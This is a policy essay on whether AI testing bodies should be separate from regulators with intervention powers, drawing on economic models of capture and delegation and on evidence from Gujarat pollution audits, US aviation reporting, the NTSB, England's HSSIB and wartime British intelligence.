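The institute's bias could also come from the company, which might offer testers money or, more plausibly, good jobs later on. Economists who model this kind of capture usually start from Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, in which an organisation employs an agent and a supervisor watches the agent. The supervisor either learns the truth or learns nothing, an assumption that Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, describe as standard since Tirole. The agent can pay the supervisor to hide evidence. To prevent this, the organisation must reward the supervisor enough for evidence that the agent cannot profitably outbid it. No bribe is then paid, but the possibility of bribery makes honest supervision more expensive.

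If supervisors would report honestly anyway, there is no extra expense. The conclusion that nobody takes a bribe also depends on supervisors being alike. If some are more corruptible than others and the organisation cannot tell which, it may do better to tolerate occasional bribery than to pay everyone enough to refuse. Tirole's supervisor can be bribed even though it has no power to punish anyone, so taking intervention powers away from a monitor does not remove the danger of capture. A company will pay for silence whenever the monitor's report would lead somebody else to act.

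Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, asked whether dividing the supervisor's job would make capture cheaper to prevent. They assumed that several regulators each learn something different about a firm and that all of them are open to corruption. A single regulator who knows everything can judge exactly how large a bribe the firm would pay. Regulators who know only part of the story have to bargain without knowing this, so their corrupt deals are less efficient and the government can outbid those deals with smaller payments.

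This holds as long as regulators make only safe offers, which Laffont and Martimort define as offers the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. The benefit should also shrink if the regulators tell each other what they know. Limiting communication between separate AI bodies therefore makes them harder to corrupt, but also slower and less well informed, because a regulator needs the institute's findings quickly and in full.

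Hiriart and colleagues instead modelled two monitors, one that inspects a firm before any accident and another that investigates afterwards. The firm can take costly precautions that make an accident less likely. It earns a reward if no accident happens, but forfeits the reward if the inspector proves that it skimped on them. After an accident, the firm has no reward left to lose, but it has some hidden money for bribes.

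The crucial assumption is that bribery becomes more wasteful as bribes get larger, for instance because big payments are harder to hide. A corrupt firm therefore prefers to pay the same moderate sum whatever happens, which it can do if one body handles both inspections and investigations. If an independent investigator arrives after the accident, he may discover the bribe along with the skimping, so the firm and the inspector can profit from a bribe only when the investigator finds nothing. The firm then has to make its payments in fewer cases, which makes each one larger and more wasteful.

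Suppose, for illustration, that hiding the evidence is worth 0.4 to the firm, and that a bribe of size x is worth only x − x²/2 to the inspector. A combined monitor that is paid 0.4 whatever happens gets a benefit of 0.32, so the government must offer 0.32 to keep it honest. If an independent investigator would expose the bribe one time in five, the firm can pay 0.5 in the other four cases, which still costs it 0.4 on average. The inspector then gets a benefit of 0.375 four times in five, an average of 0.30, so the government has to offer only 0.30. In general, the cost of keeping the inspector honest falls from k(S) to αk(S/α), where S is what the firm has at stake, k gives the inspector's benefit from a bribe, and α is the chance that no later investigation succeeds.

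The later investigator cannot punish the firm, which has already lost its reward. He is useful only because he makes the earlier inspector harder to bribe. Some later investigations are therefore worth paying for when the two bodies are separate, but none are when one body does both jobs. Hiriart and colleagues compare this to a reform in Canada, where the Department of Transport had investigated aviation accidents while also setting safety standards, licensing airlines and running air traffic control. The government gave accident investigation to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

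In the model, the inspector who finds the firm skimping also imposes the fine. The result is therefore a good argument for having a second monitor but a much weaker one for taking enforcement away from the first. An AI version of this reform could leave testing and enforcement together in one regulator and have another body investigate incidents such as the break-ins of summer 2026.

The advantage of separation disappears if the monitors are honest, or if large bribes are no more wasteful per euro than small ones. Hiriart and colleagues also assume that the two monitors do not collude with each other. When they allowed for the firm bribing both, the government had to pay the second monitor as well, and separation was better only if early inspections were frequent enough. The cost of setting up a second agency can also cancel the gain. They therefore expect separation to suit mature industries,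 where routine has made inspections cheap. Testing advanced AI is still expensive and far from routine.

Hiriart and colleagues cite an older objection to adding officials, from 1993 work by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Shleifer and Vishny found that when several officials control the same firm, each sets his own bribe without regard to the others, and the total becomes excessive. Hiriart and colleagues reply that this work takes the firm's stake in bribery as given and leaves out what a government might do to limit competition among its officials. Their reply is less helpful in a country whose government cannot or will not limit that competition.

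### Keeping a promise to inspect

Tax audits deter cheating, but once people have filed honest returns, auditing them wastes money. A government that cares about waste will be tempted to skip the audits it threatened, and taxpayers who expect this will cheat.

*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) offers a way around a government's temptation to change its audit policy later. It assumes that the government can bind itself only to the policy's broad totals, because the public cannot verify how the audit budget was divided in detail. If the government controls the details itself, it does worse than if it could bind itself completely. It can close that gap by handing audit policy to a manager and rewarding him through a simple scheme based on the same public totals. The manager cares about his reward, so he doesn't share the government's temptation.

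A minister who has promised to hold back dangerous AI systems may waver on release day, under simultaneous pressure from an eager public, nervous investors and an angry ally. An official whose career depends on applying a published standard is more likely to keep the promise, and companies that know this will take the standard more seriously beforehand. Delegating the decision to such an official could therefore make enforcement more credible without new powers or harsher penalties.

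In Melumad and Mookherjee's model, a manager decides whom to audit, so their result is mainly relevant to how independent oversight should be of ministers. A combined agency outside a ministry could have that independence, and so could two separate agencies. The scheme also needs published figures, such as how many systems the body tested and what it spent. It would be hard to run in the United States at present, because the White House has kept its testing framework secret and the testing centre has stopped publishing assessments.

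Appointing an especially stubborn official helps only because the government cannot bind itself. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein note in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* that delegation can at best equal central decision-making wherever the "revelation principle" applies, and is often worse. Under that principle, an authority that can write a complete contract and stick to it can do as well as under any other arrangement by asking everyone for the truth and deciding for itself. A legislature that could write a precise rule, such as an automatic halt when an AI system fails a named test, would get most of the benefit without such an official. But the rule would have to anticipate the dangers that matter, which is difficult when the systems change every few months.

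Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, found that an authority that cannot commit to audits carries them out more often than one that can. Without commitment, the contract has to make auditing worthwhile for the authority as well as compliance worthwhile for the agent, and auditing is worthwhile only if there is some cheating to find. By this reasoning, an AI Office may send out many requests for information because companies have not been complying, so a high number of requests doesn't necessarily mean that companies fear it.

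Separating regulators may also be a response to a government's limited ability to commit, as *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) argues. In its model, a firm with two regulators instead of one profits less from knowing more than they do, but resources are allocated less efficiently. A second AI regulator might likewise stop a company from exploiting what only it knows, but also block some releases that would have done more good than harm.

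### Authority and the effort to find out

Most of these models either assume what the monitor learns or leave it to luck. Real testers choose how hard to look, and they may look harder if their findings affect the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this choice in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior and a subordinate each spend effort learning which of several projects is best. A superior with the right to decide picks her own favourite if she knows the facts. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be worse.

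When a superior keeps the power to decide, her subordinate expects her to overrule him some of the time, so he puts less effort into learning about the possible projects. Giving him the decision makes him work harder, but she loses control and sometimes gets a project she would not have chosen.

The same logic applies to a testing institute and a regulator. Suppose the institute values its own preferred outcome at 0.8 and the regulator's at 0.4, and the regulator learns the facts on its own half the time. The institute can learn them with probability e, but the effort reduces its payoff by e²/2. If the regulator decides, the institute's finding matters only when the regulator hasn't learned the facts, so it is worth 0.4 on average to the institute, which chooses e = 0.4. If the institute decides, a finding is worth 0.8 when the regulator hasn't learned the facts and an extra 0.4 when it has.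 The average is 0.6, so the institute chooses e = 0.6. Giving the institute the power to intervene therefore raises its chance of discovering the danger from 0.4 to 0.6.

Aghion and Tirole's footnotes contain an exception. Giving the subordinate authority can make him work less if he has a pet project that he can choose without investigating anything and that the superior would hate. For an AI institute with the power to block releases, the pet project might be to block everything, since nobody can blame the institute for a disaster that never happened. If blocking without testing is worth 0.5 to the institute, a finding adds only 0.3, and its effort e falls to 0.3, below the level it chose when the regulator was in charge. The paper's remedy is to rule out the pet project in advance or let the superior veto it. A law could do something similar by allowing a halt only when the institute has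 documented a specific finding.

A temporary stop power resembles what Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate can act without permission and the superior can stop him afterwards at some loss. Because she intervenes only when the stakes justify that loss, he keeps more initiative than if he needed prior approval, though less than if she could never overrule him. This result is more favorable to the temporary stop power than Dessein's because Dessein assumes the subordinate is already well informed, while Aghion and Tirole assume he needs an incentive to gather information.

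Legally separate bodies may also be less separate in practice. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior who has little time investigates briefly and is more likely to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. Having too many subordinates has a similar effect. A regulator with twelve days and several companies to watch might simply adopt the institute's recommendations. The institute would then have real authority without formal responsibility for the decision, and a company that challenged the decision would face a regulator that had never properly examined the question.

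Of these models, Aghion and Tirole's comes closest to modelling candour. They give the subordinate some early information that would make the superior's investigation easier, and ask whether he shares it. If the subordinate keeps the right to decide, he gains from a better-informed superior, who may suggest something useful when he has found nothing himself. If the superior can overrule him, sharing is risky, and he does it only if he expects to benefit more from her informed choice than from the chance of getting his own way.

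In AI oversight, the company would be the subordinate and the monitor would be the superior. If a company has a 60 per cent chance of working out its preferred release plan, and the monitor's preferred plan would give it only 30 per cent as much benefit, it keeps quiet. If the monitor's plan would give it 80 per cent as much, it talks. When AISI tells a company how its safeguards failed and leaves it to fix them, the company has little to fear from explaining how the safeguards work. It would have more to fear from a body that could postpone the release.

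This supports the claim that companies tell more to a monitor without intervention powers, but only where the company and the monitor want quite different things. If their aims are close and sharing information takes effort, the company may tell more to a monitor with authority, because a company that can decide for itself may not bother to share. Aghion and Tirole also doubt that an independent agent would always share once money was involved, since the agent might hide how much the two sides agree in order to bargain for better terms. Neither version includes compelled access, which would make the company's willingness to share less important.

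Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered a different problem of effort, which arises when there may be evidence on both sides of a question. In their model, an organisation can reward investigators only according to the decision that follows, not for the evidence itself. Evidence for a change leads to that change, evidence against it leads to a change in the opposite direction, and evidence on both sides cancels out, leaving things as they are. An investigator who earns a bonus when things change will stop after finding evidence on one side, since more searching could only lose him the bonus. If he earns it when nothing changes, he can collect it by finding nothing. It is therefore hard to make one person search thoroughly for both kinds of evidence, but two advocates, each rewarded for winning, will do it between them.

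A combined AI body, much like the model's single investigator, has to look for signs of both danger and safety in a system and then decide. With separate bodies, the institute could concentrate on finding danger, the company could make the case for safety, and a regulator could hear both. The institute would not need to be neutral, although the model does not include the public, who might trust its findings less if it openly took sides.

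The case for advocates weakens if the organisation can reward evidence directly, for instance by paying testers for each flaw that others can reproduce, whichever side it helps. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that damages their cause, so the regulator needs a way to uncover it. The two sides must also be able to search for evidence about equally well. An AI company knows how it trained its system, while AISI's researchers do not, so a regulator that relied on both might get a thorough case from the company and mostly guesses from AISI.

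## Measured results from auditing, aviation and banking

The answers that formal models give depend on figures that have to be measured, such as how much the power to intervene biases a monitor, or how much less people tell a monitor that can punish them. Nobody has measured either for AI. The closest evidence comes from factories in western India, American aviation and American banks, and from an English dispute over who should investigate safety failures in healthcare. Most of it addresses the question only indirectly, so it matters what each study compared.

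### Who pays the auditor

The Pollution Control Board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, is a combined body. It inspects the roughly 20,000 plants it oversees, and can close them or have their water and electricity cut off. In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that inspections were failing and required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors. An auditor had to visit the plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to both the plant and the board. The auditors could not penalise plants, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

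By 2009, plants, auditors and the board all agreed that the audits were unreliable. A plant could often buy a report for less than it would have cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them. The board thought the readings were too inaccurate to act on and barely reviewed them. Industry then unsuccessfully asked the court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following up on them.

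*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board, that changed the auditors' incentives. The sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen by lot, entered a new system for two years, in which the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of an audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

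The colleges also repeated some measurements at plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance.

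Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the trial had changed how firms behaved and not simply attracted more honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39 per cent of the particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14 per cent.

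The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste received no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest audit, since the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

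The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this change helped, but there was no randomised comparison of it. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, although the rates were similar in both groups.

This trial tested the effect of making auditors independent of the firms they monitored, not of separating them from the regulator. Under both the old system and the new, every auditor worked outside the regulator and reported to it, and the regulator's powers never changed. The old system's reports were close to worthless even though the auditors were entirely separate from the regulator. Anyone who proposes a separate AI testing institute on the ground that separation makes findings believable has to explain this result.

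The trial suggests that a monitor may not need intervention powers of its own. The auditors had none, and plants still cut their pollution once the audits became honest. But the board could act on the readings, and in the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. The same audits might have achieved nothing if the board had never punished anyone.

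The colleges checked the auditors' work, somewhat like the second investigator in the model by Hiriart and colleagues. At the end of the first year, the board received only summaries of how accurate the auditors had been, so it could not use them to punish particular plants. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. Tentative evidence suggests that auditors who had just had a reading checked there became more accurate at other old-system plants.

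Embedded evaluators at AI companies are in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors, because the company admits them and can dismiss them. Under a system closer to Gujarat's new one, companies would pay into a common fund, and somebody else would assign the evaluators and repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had several dozen audit firms to choose from. Few organisations can test an advanced model competently, and some of those may have commercial ties to its developer.

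### Letting inspectors choose

The same team ran a second trial in Gujarat at the same time, on the board's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

According to an earlier version of the study, these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. The researchers think the extra inspections achieved so little because they went to the wrong plants. When the board chooses where to inspect, it concentrates on the plants it expects to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues report that in a year it may inspect such a plant ten times, while half of all plants receive less than one visit.

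To estimate the value of that freedom, the researchers built a statistical model of how plants and the board respond to each other. In the 2014 working paper, they used data on 10,000 of these interactions and found that an average inspection in the trial group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits found fewer of the extreme polluters who received the heavy penalties. In the published study's simulations, inspections that the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The trial did not measure this difference directly. The researchers also concluded that the board knew too little about how much plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

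A law that made an AI institute test every new system equally thoroughly could waste effort in the same way. The institute would do better to spend most of its time on the systems it finds most worrying. A combined body has an advantage in choosing those systems if its enforcement staff remember which companies have misled them before. To choose equally well, a separate institute would need the regulator to agree to share its records.

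But the study did not compare a combined body with separate ones. The inspectors on both random and targeted visits worked for the board, which decided on penalties in both cases. The advantage came from choosing where to look, which a separate inspectorate could also be free to do. Random checks are still useful because they can reveal that inspectors are wrong about who is dangerous.

### Giving incident reports to someone else

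American aviation is a more direct case of moving information away from a regulator. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

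The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme in the spring of 1975 to collect reports of near misses. It promised not to discipline most people who reported their own mistakes, but pilots and air traffic controllers were still wary because the FAA could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked the space agency, NASA, to run the scheme. NASA knew a great deal about aviation and had no power over pilots. It began receiving reports in April 1976, and the FAA went on paying for the work.

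The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, keeps reporters' identities confidential. A pilot writes an account on a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call with questions, then return the strip to the pilot and remove identifying details from the account before anyone else sees it. If they spot an urgent hazard, they can alert the FAA without saying who reported it. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports to punish people. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

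The second protection is a limited immunity, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, the agency may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time.

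Reports to NASA grew from roughly 400 a month in the early years to around 2,000 a week recently, for a total of more than two million. But flying also increased over the same period, electronic forms made reporting easier, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own schemes. The counts also don't measure how often mistakes happen, since a pilot who expects to get in trouble has an extra reason to report.

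The 1976 handover is more informative than the later growth. The FAA had already offered protection from discipline when it ran the scheme itself, so the main change was who received the reports. The FAA evidently thought this mattered, even though it had good reason to keep the information itself. However, its own scheme lasted only about a year and there was no comparison group, so nobody can measure the gain in candour.

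The FAA kept its monitoring powers after the change, and went on inspecting aircraft, examining pilots and imposing penalties. NASA added a channel for information that the FAA could not easily get by inspection, such as what two pilots misunderstood on a flight where nothing visibly went wrong. A government could do the same for AI by keeping a regulator that both monitors and intervenes, and having another body take confidential reports from engineers. The EU's whistleblower channel does not do this, because its reports go to the AI Office itself.

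The immunity the FAA offers pilots would be harder to copy in AI. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. An engineer at an AI company probably fears her employer more than the regulator, so a regulator's promise not to fine her would do little to protect her if the company could work out who had spoken.

### An investigator that can only recommend

The US government also keeps accident investigation outside the regulator, for a different reason. Congress established the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within the new Department of Transportation in 1967 to find the causes of transport accidents, then moved it out in 1974. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the lawmakers' view that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The department writes safety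 rules and runs parts of the transport system, including air traffic control through the FAA, so an accident may expose faults in its own work.

Congress was worried about conflicts of interest and about whether people would believe the findings. Its reasoning applies more to an AI regulator that investigates harm from a system it approved than to one that tests a system before release.

NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) states that the board cannot regulate anyone or start enforcement action. It does hear appeals from pilots and mariners whom the FAA or the Coast Guard has penalised. Its influence over safety comes from its recommendations. It had issued 15,682 by September 2025, including 138 in the previous 12 months. Of those 138, 56 went to the federal government, 39 to companies and most of the rest to industry associations and to state and local governments.

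By the board's own count, recipients had carried out 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed by August 2024. This is a high figure for a body that cannot compel anyone, but the board itself decides whether a response is good enough, and the percentage leaves out recommendations that are still open. There were 1,143 of those in September 2025, 40 per cent of them about highways. The percentage may also leave out some categories of closed recommendation, because subtracting the open recommendations from all those issued gives about 14,500, well above 12,700. If recipients carried out none of the missing closed recommendations, the share would be nearer 72 per cent.

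Even a perfectly reliable percentage would not show how much the board had changed. Some recipients would have acted anyway after a fatal crash, and a board that wanted a good score could recommend only what people were willing to do. The figure does refute the claim that a monitor without intervention powers will be ignored. It cannot show whether a board that could issue orders would have done better, because the United States has not had one.

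Accident investigations are slow. The National Transportation Safety Board took an average of 20.3 months to publish its report after an accident, according to a staff paper in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022). The paper covers 99 reports from 2016 to 2020, a period in which the yearly average rose from 18.7 months to 21.6. Railway cases took longest, averaging 24.4 months. These figures exclude the time that regulators and companies then take to act.

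Separation explains at most part of this delay. Wherever they worked, investigators would have to recover wreckage, test components and reconstruct what people did. The committee's chairman pointed out that the Department of Transportation had gained more than 2,000 employees in ten years while the board's staff had not grown. But an investigator of AI that needed twenty months would report on a model that the developer had long ago replaced.

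For more than a decade of this period, American airlines had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights, according to the same staff paper. Nothing in the record separates the board's contribution from the safety work of the FAA, the airlines and the aircraft manufacturers, although supporters of independent investigation like to cite such figures.

### England's attempt to merge an investigator with a regulator

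England recently came close to reversing this kind of separation in healthcare. Its Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) copies the accident investigators of other industries. It began in 2017 as a branch of another health service organisation and became a separate public body in 2023. HSSIB looks for the causes of harm to patients without assigning blame. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents, but it cannot order a hospital to change anything. The law also creates a "safe space" by generally barring HSSIB from disclosing what people tell it in an investigation.

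In July 2025 a government review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care providers and can prosecute them. Healthcare Management's *Streeting promises to 'streamline patient safety landscape'* reports that HSSIB would have continued as a "discrete branch" of the regulator. The separation between the two would therefore have been internal. Dash thought that too many organisations were producing too many recommendations, with little improvement as a result.

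The government accepted the idea of a merger and put it into a Health Bill in May 2026. Its main argument, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), was that hospitals would take a safety recommendation more seriously if it came from their regulator. It also argued that the CQC's inspectors could learn from the investigators. The government did not expect the merger to damage candour, because the law would preserve the safe space by forbidding investigators to share protected material with CQC colleagues outside their branch, apart from some statutory exceptions.

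Others doubted that hospital staff would trust a barrier inside the regulator. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026), a network of patient safety managers feared that staff would share less, and questioned whether the protections would last. In a Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, an MP pointed out that the CQC has a legal duty to act on the information it receives. A nurse deciding whether to describe her own mistake would have to trust that this duty did not apply to what she told investigators.

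The regulator, the CQC, had doubts too, although the merger would have enlarged it. Pulse Today reports that the CQC told MPs it would have a conflict of interest in protecting the safe space between its investigating and regulating branches. It also warned that it might have to argue against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. This is presumably because one branch could seek material that the other had to protect. MPs considering the bill in July had an amendment before them that would have created a separate committee within the CQC to oversee the investigators (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*). HSSIB (2026) focused on keeping its work separate from regulation if the merger went ahead.

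It was also unclear whether the CQC was fit to take on more work. The minister who published the Dash review said that an earlier inquiry had shown the regulator "had been letting people down", according to UK Parliament's *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England* (2025). The government promised to delay the transfer until the CQC had improved. Merging a monitor into a weak regulator puts the monitor's reputation at risk even if the barrier between the branches holds.

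The government dropped the plan in October 2026. On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its description of the bill to say that the latest proposals preserved HSSIB's current legal status. Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), published in mid-November, says the bill has moved to the House of Lords. HSSIB therefore remains separate, but Parliament has not yet passed the bill.

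The merger never happened, so nobody can compare what staff disclosed before and after it. Campaigners cite a survey, reported in Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026*, in which nearly two-fifths of health service staff said they did not feel safe speaking up. The survey covers raising concerns at work in general, so it is weak evidence of how staff treat HSSIB and weaker evidence of how they would treat a branch of the CQC. The best evidence is the CQC's own testimony, because organisations rarely list the problems with their own expansion. But that testimony describes a risk rather than an observed result, and the CQC also had practical reasons to avoid extra work while it was trying to recover.

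### What bank examiners know, and how they judge it

Bank examiners regularly give every firm they oversee a numerical rating, which factory inspectors and accident investigators seldom do. American supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on matters such as its capital, the quality of its loans and its management. The ratings are confidential, but economists with access to them have studied what they add to public information and whether they depend on who does the rating.

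*Is Bank Supervision Central to Monetary Policy?* (Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, 1999) tested whether supervising banks gives a central bank information that helps it set interest rates. The US Federal Reserve does both jobs, and some politicians wanted to take supervision away from it, as Britain had just done with the Bank of England. The study calculated the share of the banking system's assets that belonged to banks with the worst supervisory rating. Knowing this share would have improved forecasts of inflation and unemployment by both private economists and the Federal Reserve's own staff. The study also found signs that the officials who set interest rates were using such information.

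This supports keeping monitors close to decision-makers. Examiners had learned something about the economy that professional forecasters, working from public data, had missed. But the study measured the value of that information, not how much of it would have been lost if a separate supervisor had to pass it on. A separate body could have sent the central bank the same ratings, but it might not have sent them promptly or with the background needed to interpret them.

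The parallel with AI is also loose. Interest rates affect the whole economy, so a banker who admits to bad loans does not risk a rate change aimed at her bank, whereas an AI company that admits to a dangerous flaw could well prompt an order aimed at its model. The study therefore concerns the benefit of sharing information inside one organisation. It leaves out most of the effect of companies being less candid when they fear intervention, though not all of it, because the Federal Reserve's supervisors could also punish banks.

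*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) addresses the second question. Many American banks are chartered by a state, and federal and state supervisors take turns examining them on a fixed timetable. The same bank therefore faces two supervisors who use the same rating scale, and it can't choose when to face the gentler one. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that tough supervisors simply oversee worse banks.

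Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly undid this by raising ratings more often when their turn came. Banks in states with more lenient supervisors failed more often and were less likely to repay government support. The researchers attributed the leniency to the weight that state supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

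A regulator's findings can therefore be biased without anyone being corrupt. A state official who worries about local businesses losing their credit has a respectable reason to be lenient with the local bank. Politics could bias the EU AI Office or the American testing centre in a similar way, and removing the power to intervene would not prevent this if the testers still answered to the same politicians.

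Banks reported worse loans and lower profits when federal supervisors were in charge. If firms always told less to the supervisor they feared more, banks should have reported better results to the tougher federal supervisors. Federal examiners most likely went through the loans and made banks recognise losses, which would have made the reports more accurate without making bankers more willing to talk. An AI regulator could not rely on this effect to reveal dangers that only a developer's engineers know about.

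Both kinds of supervisor could examine a bank and act against it, so the study offers no direct evidence about separating those powers. It does show the value of having two monitors, because nobody could have measured the state supervisors' leniency if they alone had examined these banks.

### Where the results agree

Gujarat's audits and the American bank ratings went wrong in different ways, but both errors came to light because a second organisation examined the same firms. Congress wanted a similar outside check when it took accident investigation away from the Department of Transportation. The best-supported lesson for AI is that someone else needs to repeat a sample of the monitoring body's tests, whether or not that body can also intervene.

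The Gujarat and NTSB cases also show that a monitor can influence what firms do without having any power over them. But the Gujarat auditors were backed by a board that could impose penalties, and many of the NTSB's recommendations go to regulators that can turn them into rules. The two cases therefore give little reason to expect similar influence from a monitor such as AISI, because no regulator has the power to act on its findings about advanced models. The FAA in 1975 and the CQC in 2026 both doubted that people would confess to the organisation that could punish them. These are informed opinions from regulators that stood to gain by thinking otherwise, but they aren't measurements.

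None of these studies compares the same monitor with and without intervention powers, but a trial could. Gujarat's board might let some inspectors close a plant on the spot and allow others only to report to a separate office, assign plants to inspectors at random, and have the colleges check what each group found and how much the plants had hidden. AI has only a handful of leading developers, too few for such a trial, and each would know which inspectors it had been assigned.

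## Intelligence and covert action in Britain and the United States, 1940 to 1961

Britain and the United States have each tried both separating covert action from intelligence gathering and combining the two, though without a comparison group. Britain took sabotage away from its foreign intelligence service in 1940 and gave it back in 1946. The United States set up a separate office for covert action in 1948 and merged it with its espionage office in 1952. In April 1961 the merged service landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

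Critics took the defeat as proof that people who gather information should not also act on it. They treated two questions as one. The first is whether the officers who collect secret intelligence should also run covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, such as funding a political party or arming rebels. The second is whether analysts, who interpret all the information, should work in the same organisation as the people who do either job.

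In AI oversight, the person who tests a model corresponds to the intelligence collector, and the person who judges what the results show together corresponds to the analyst. Intervention corresponds loosely to covert action. Foreign governments don't volunteer information to the spies who watch them, so these cases offer hardly any evidence about the candour of those being monitored. They are more useful for understanding how an organisation treats evidence once it has plans of its own.

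### Britain's wartime split

After the Bay of Pigs, articles in the New York Times praised Britain for keeping intelligence separate from covert action. One argued that officials who run both will trust their own intelligence too much and rush into action. Riffice replied to the press in a CIA article, *Intelligence and Covert Action*, pointing out that Britain had separated the two only during the war.

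The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), also called MI6, was responsible for both intelligence and covert action when the war began. In July 1940, with most of western Europe under German control, the British government gave sabotage and subversion to a new Special Operations Executive (SOE). SOE was to spread propaganda, organise resistance groups and arm them for the return of Allied armies.

SIS and SOE got in each other's way from the start. An SIS spy watching a port wanted the district to stay quiet, but an SOE saboteur who blew up a nearby railway bridge would fill it with police. Both services wanted the same brave people with local knowledge, and the same few aircraft and boats to carry them. SOE also depended on SIS for its radio links until 1942.

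SOE's worst failure was in the Netherlands. German counterintelligence caught some of the first agents SOE dropped there, made them radio false reports to London and arranged for more agents and supplies to follow. According to Riffice, the deception lasted twenty months, despite warnings that reached London, and delivered 54 agents to the Germans, who shot 48 of them. In France, SOE dropped 366 agents, and more than a quarter of them died.

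Riffice put much of the blame on separation. SOE could teach recruits to parachute and handle explosives, but it couldn't teach them how the German security services worked. SIS and the domestic security service, MI5, had experts who knew, but SOE did not consult them. The older services held back sensitive information because they feared SOE's amateurs would expose their sources.

He was defending his own agency's structure, and inexperience explains some of these disasters just as well as separation does. A new branch inside SIS, recruited in the same hurry, might have made many of the same mistakes. SIS itself had been fooled in November 1939, when German agents posing as dissidents lured two of its officers to Venlo, on the Dutch border, and kidnapped them. But the withheld information did result from separation, because an SIS chief responsible for the saboteurs' lives would have had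 a much stronger reason to share what his experts knew.

SOE and SIS did sometimes cooperate. SOE in Burma (2020), a specialist history website, describes successful operations in Burma in 1945 that SOE oversaw using SIS people, one of whom eventually led part of an SOE operation. By then the war was near its end, and both services had more experience and were supporting the same army.

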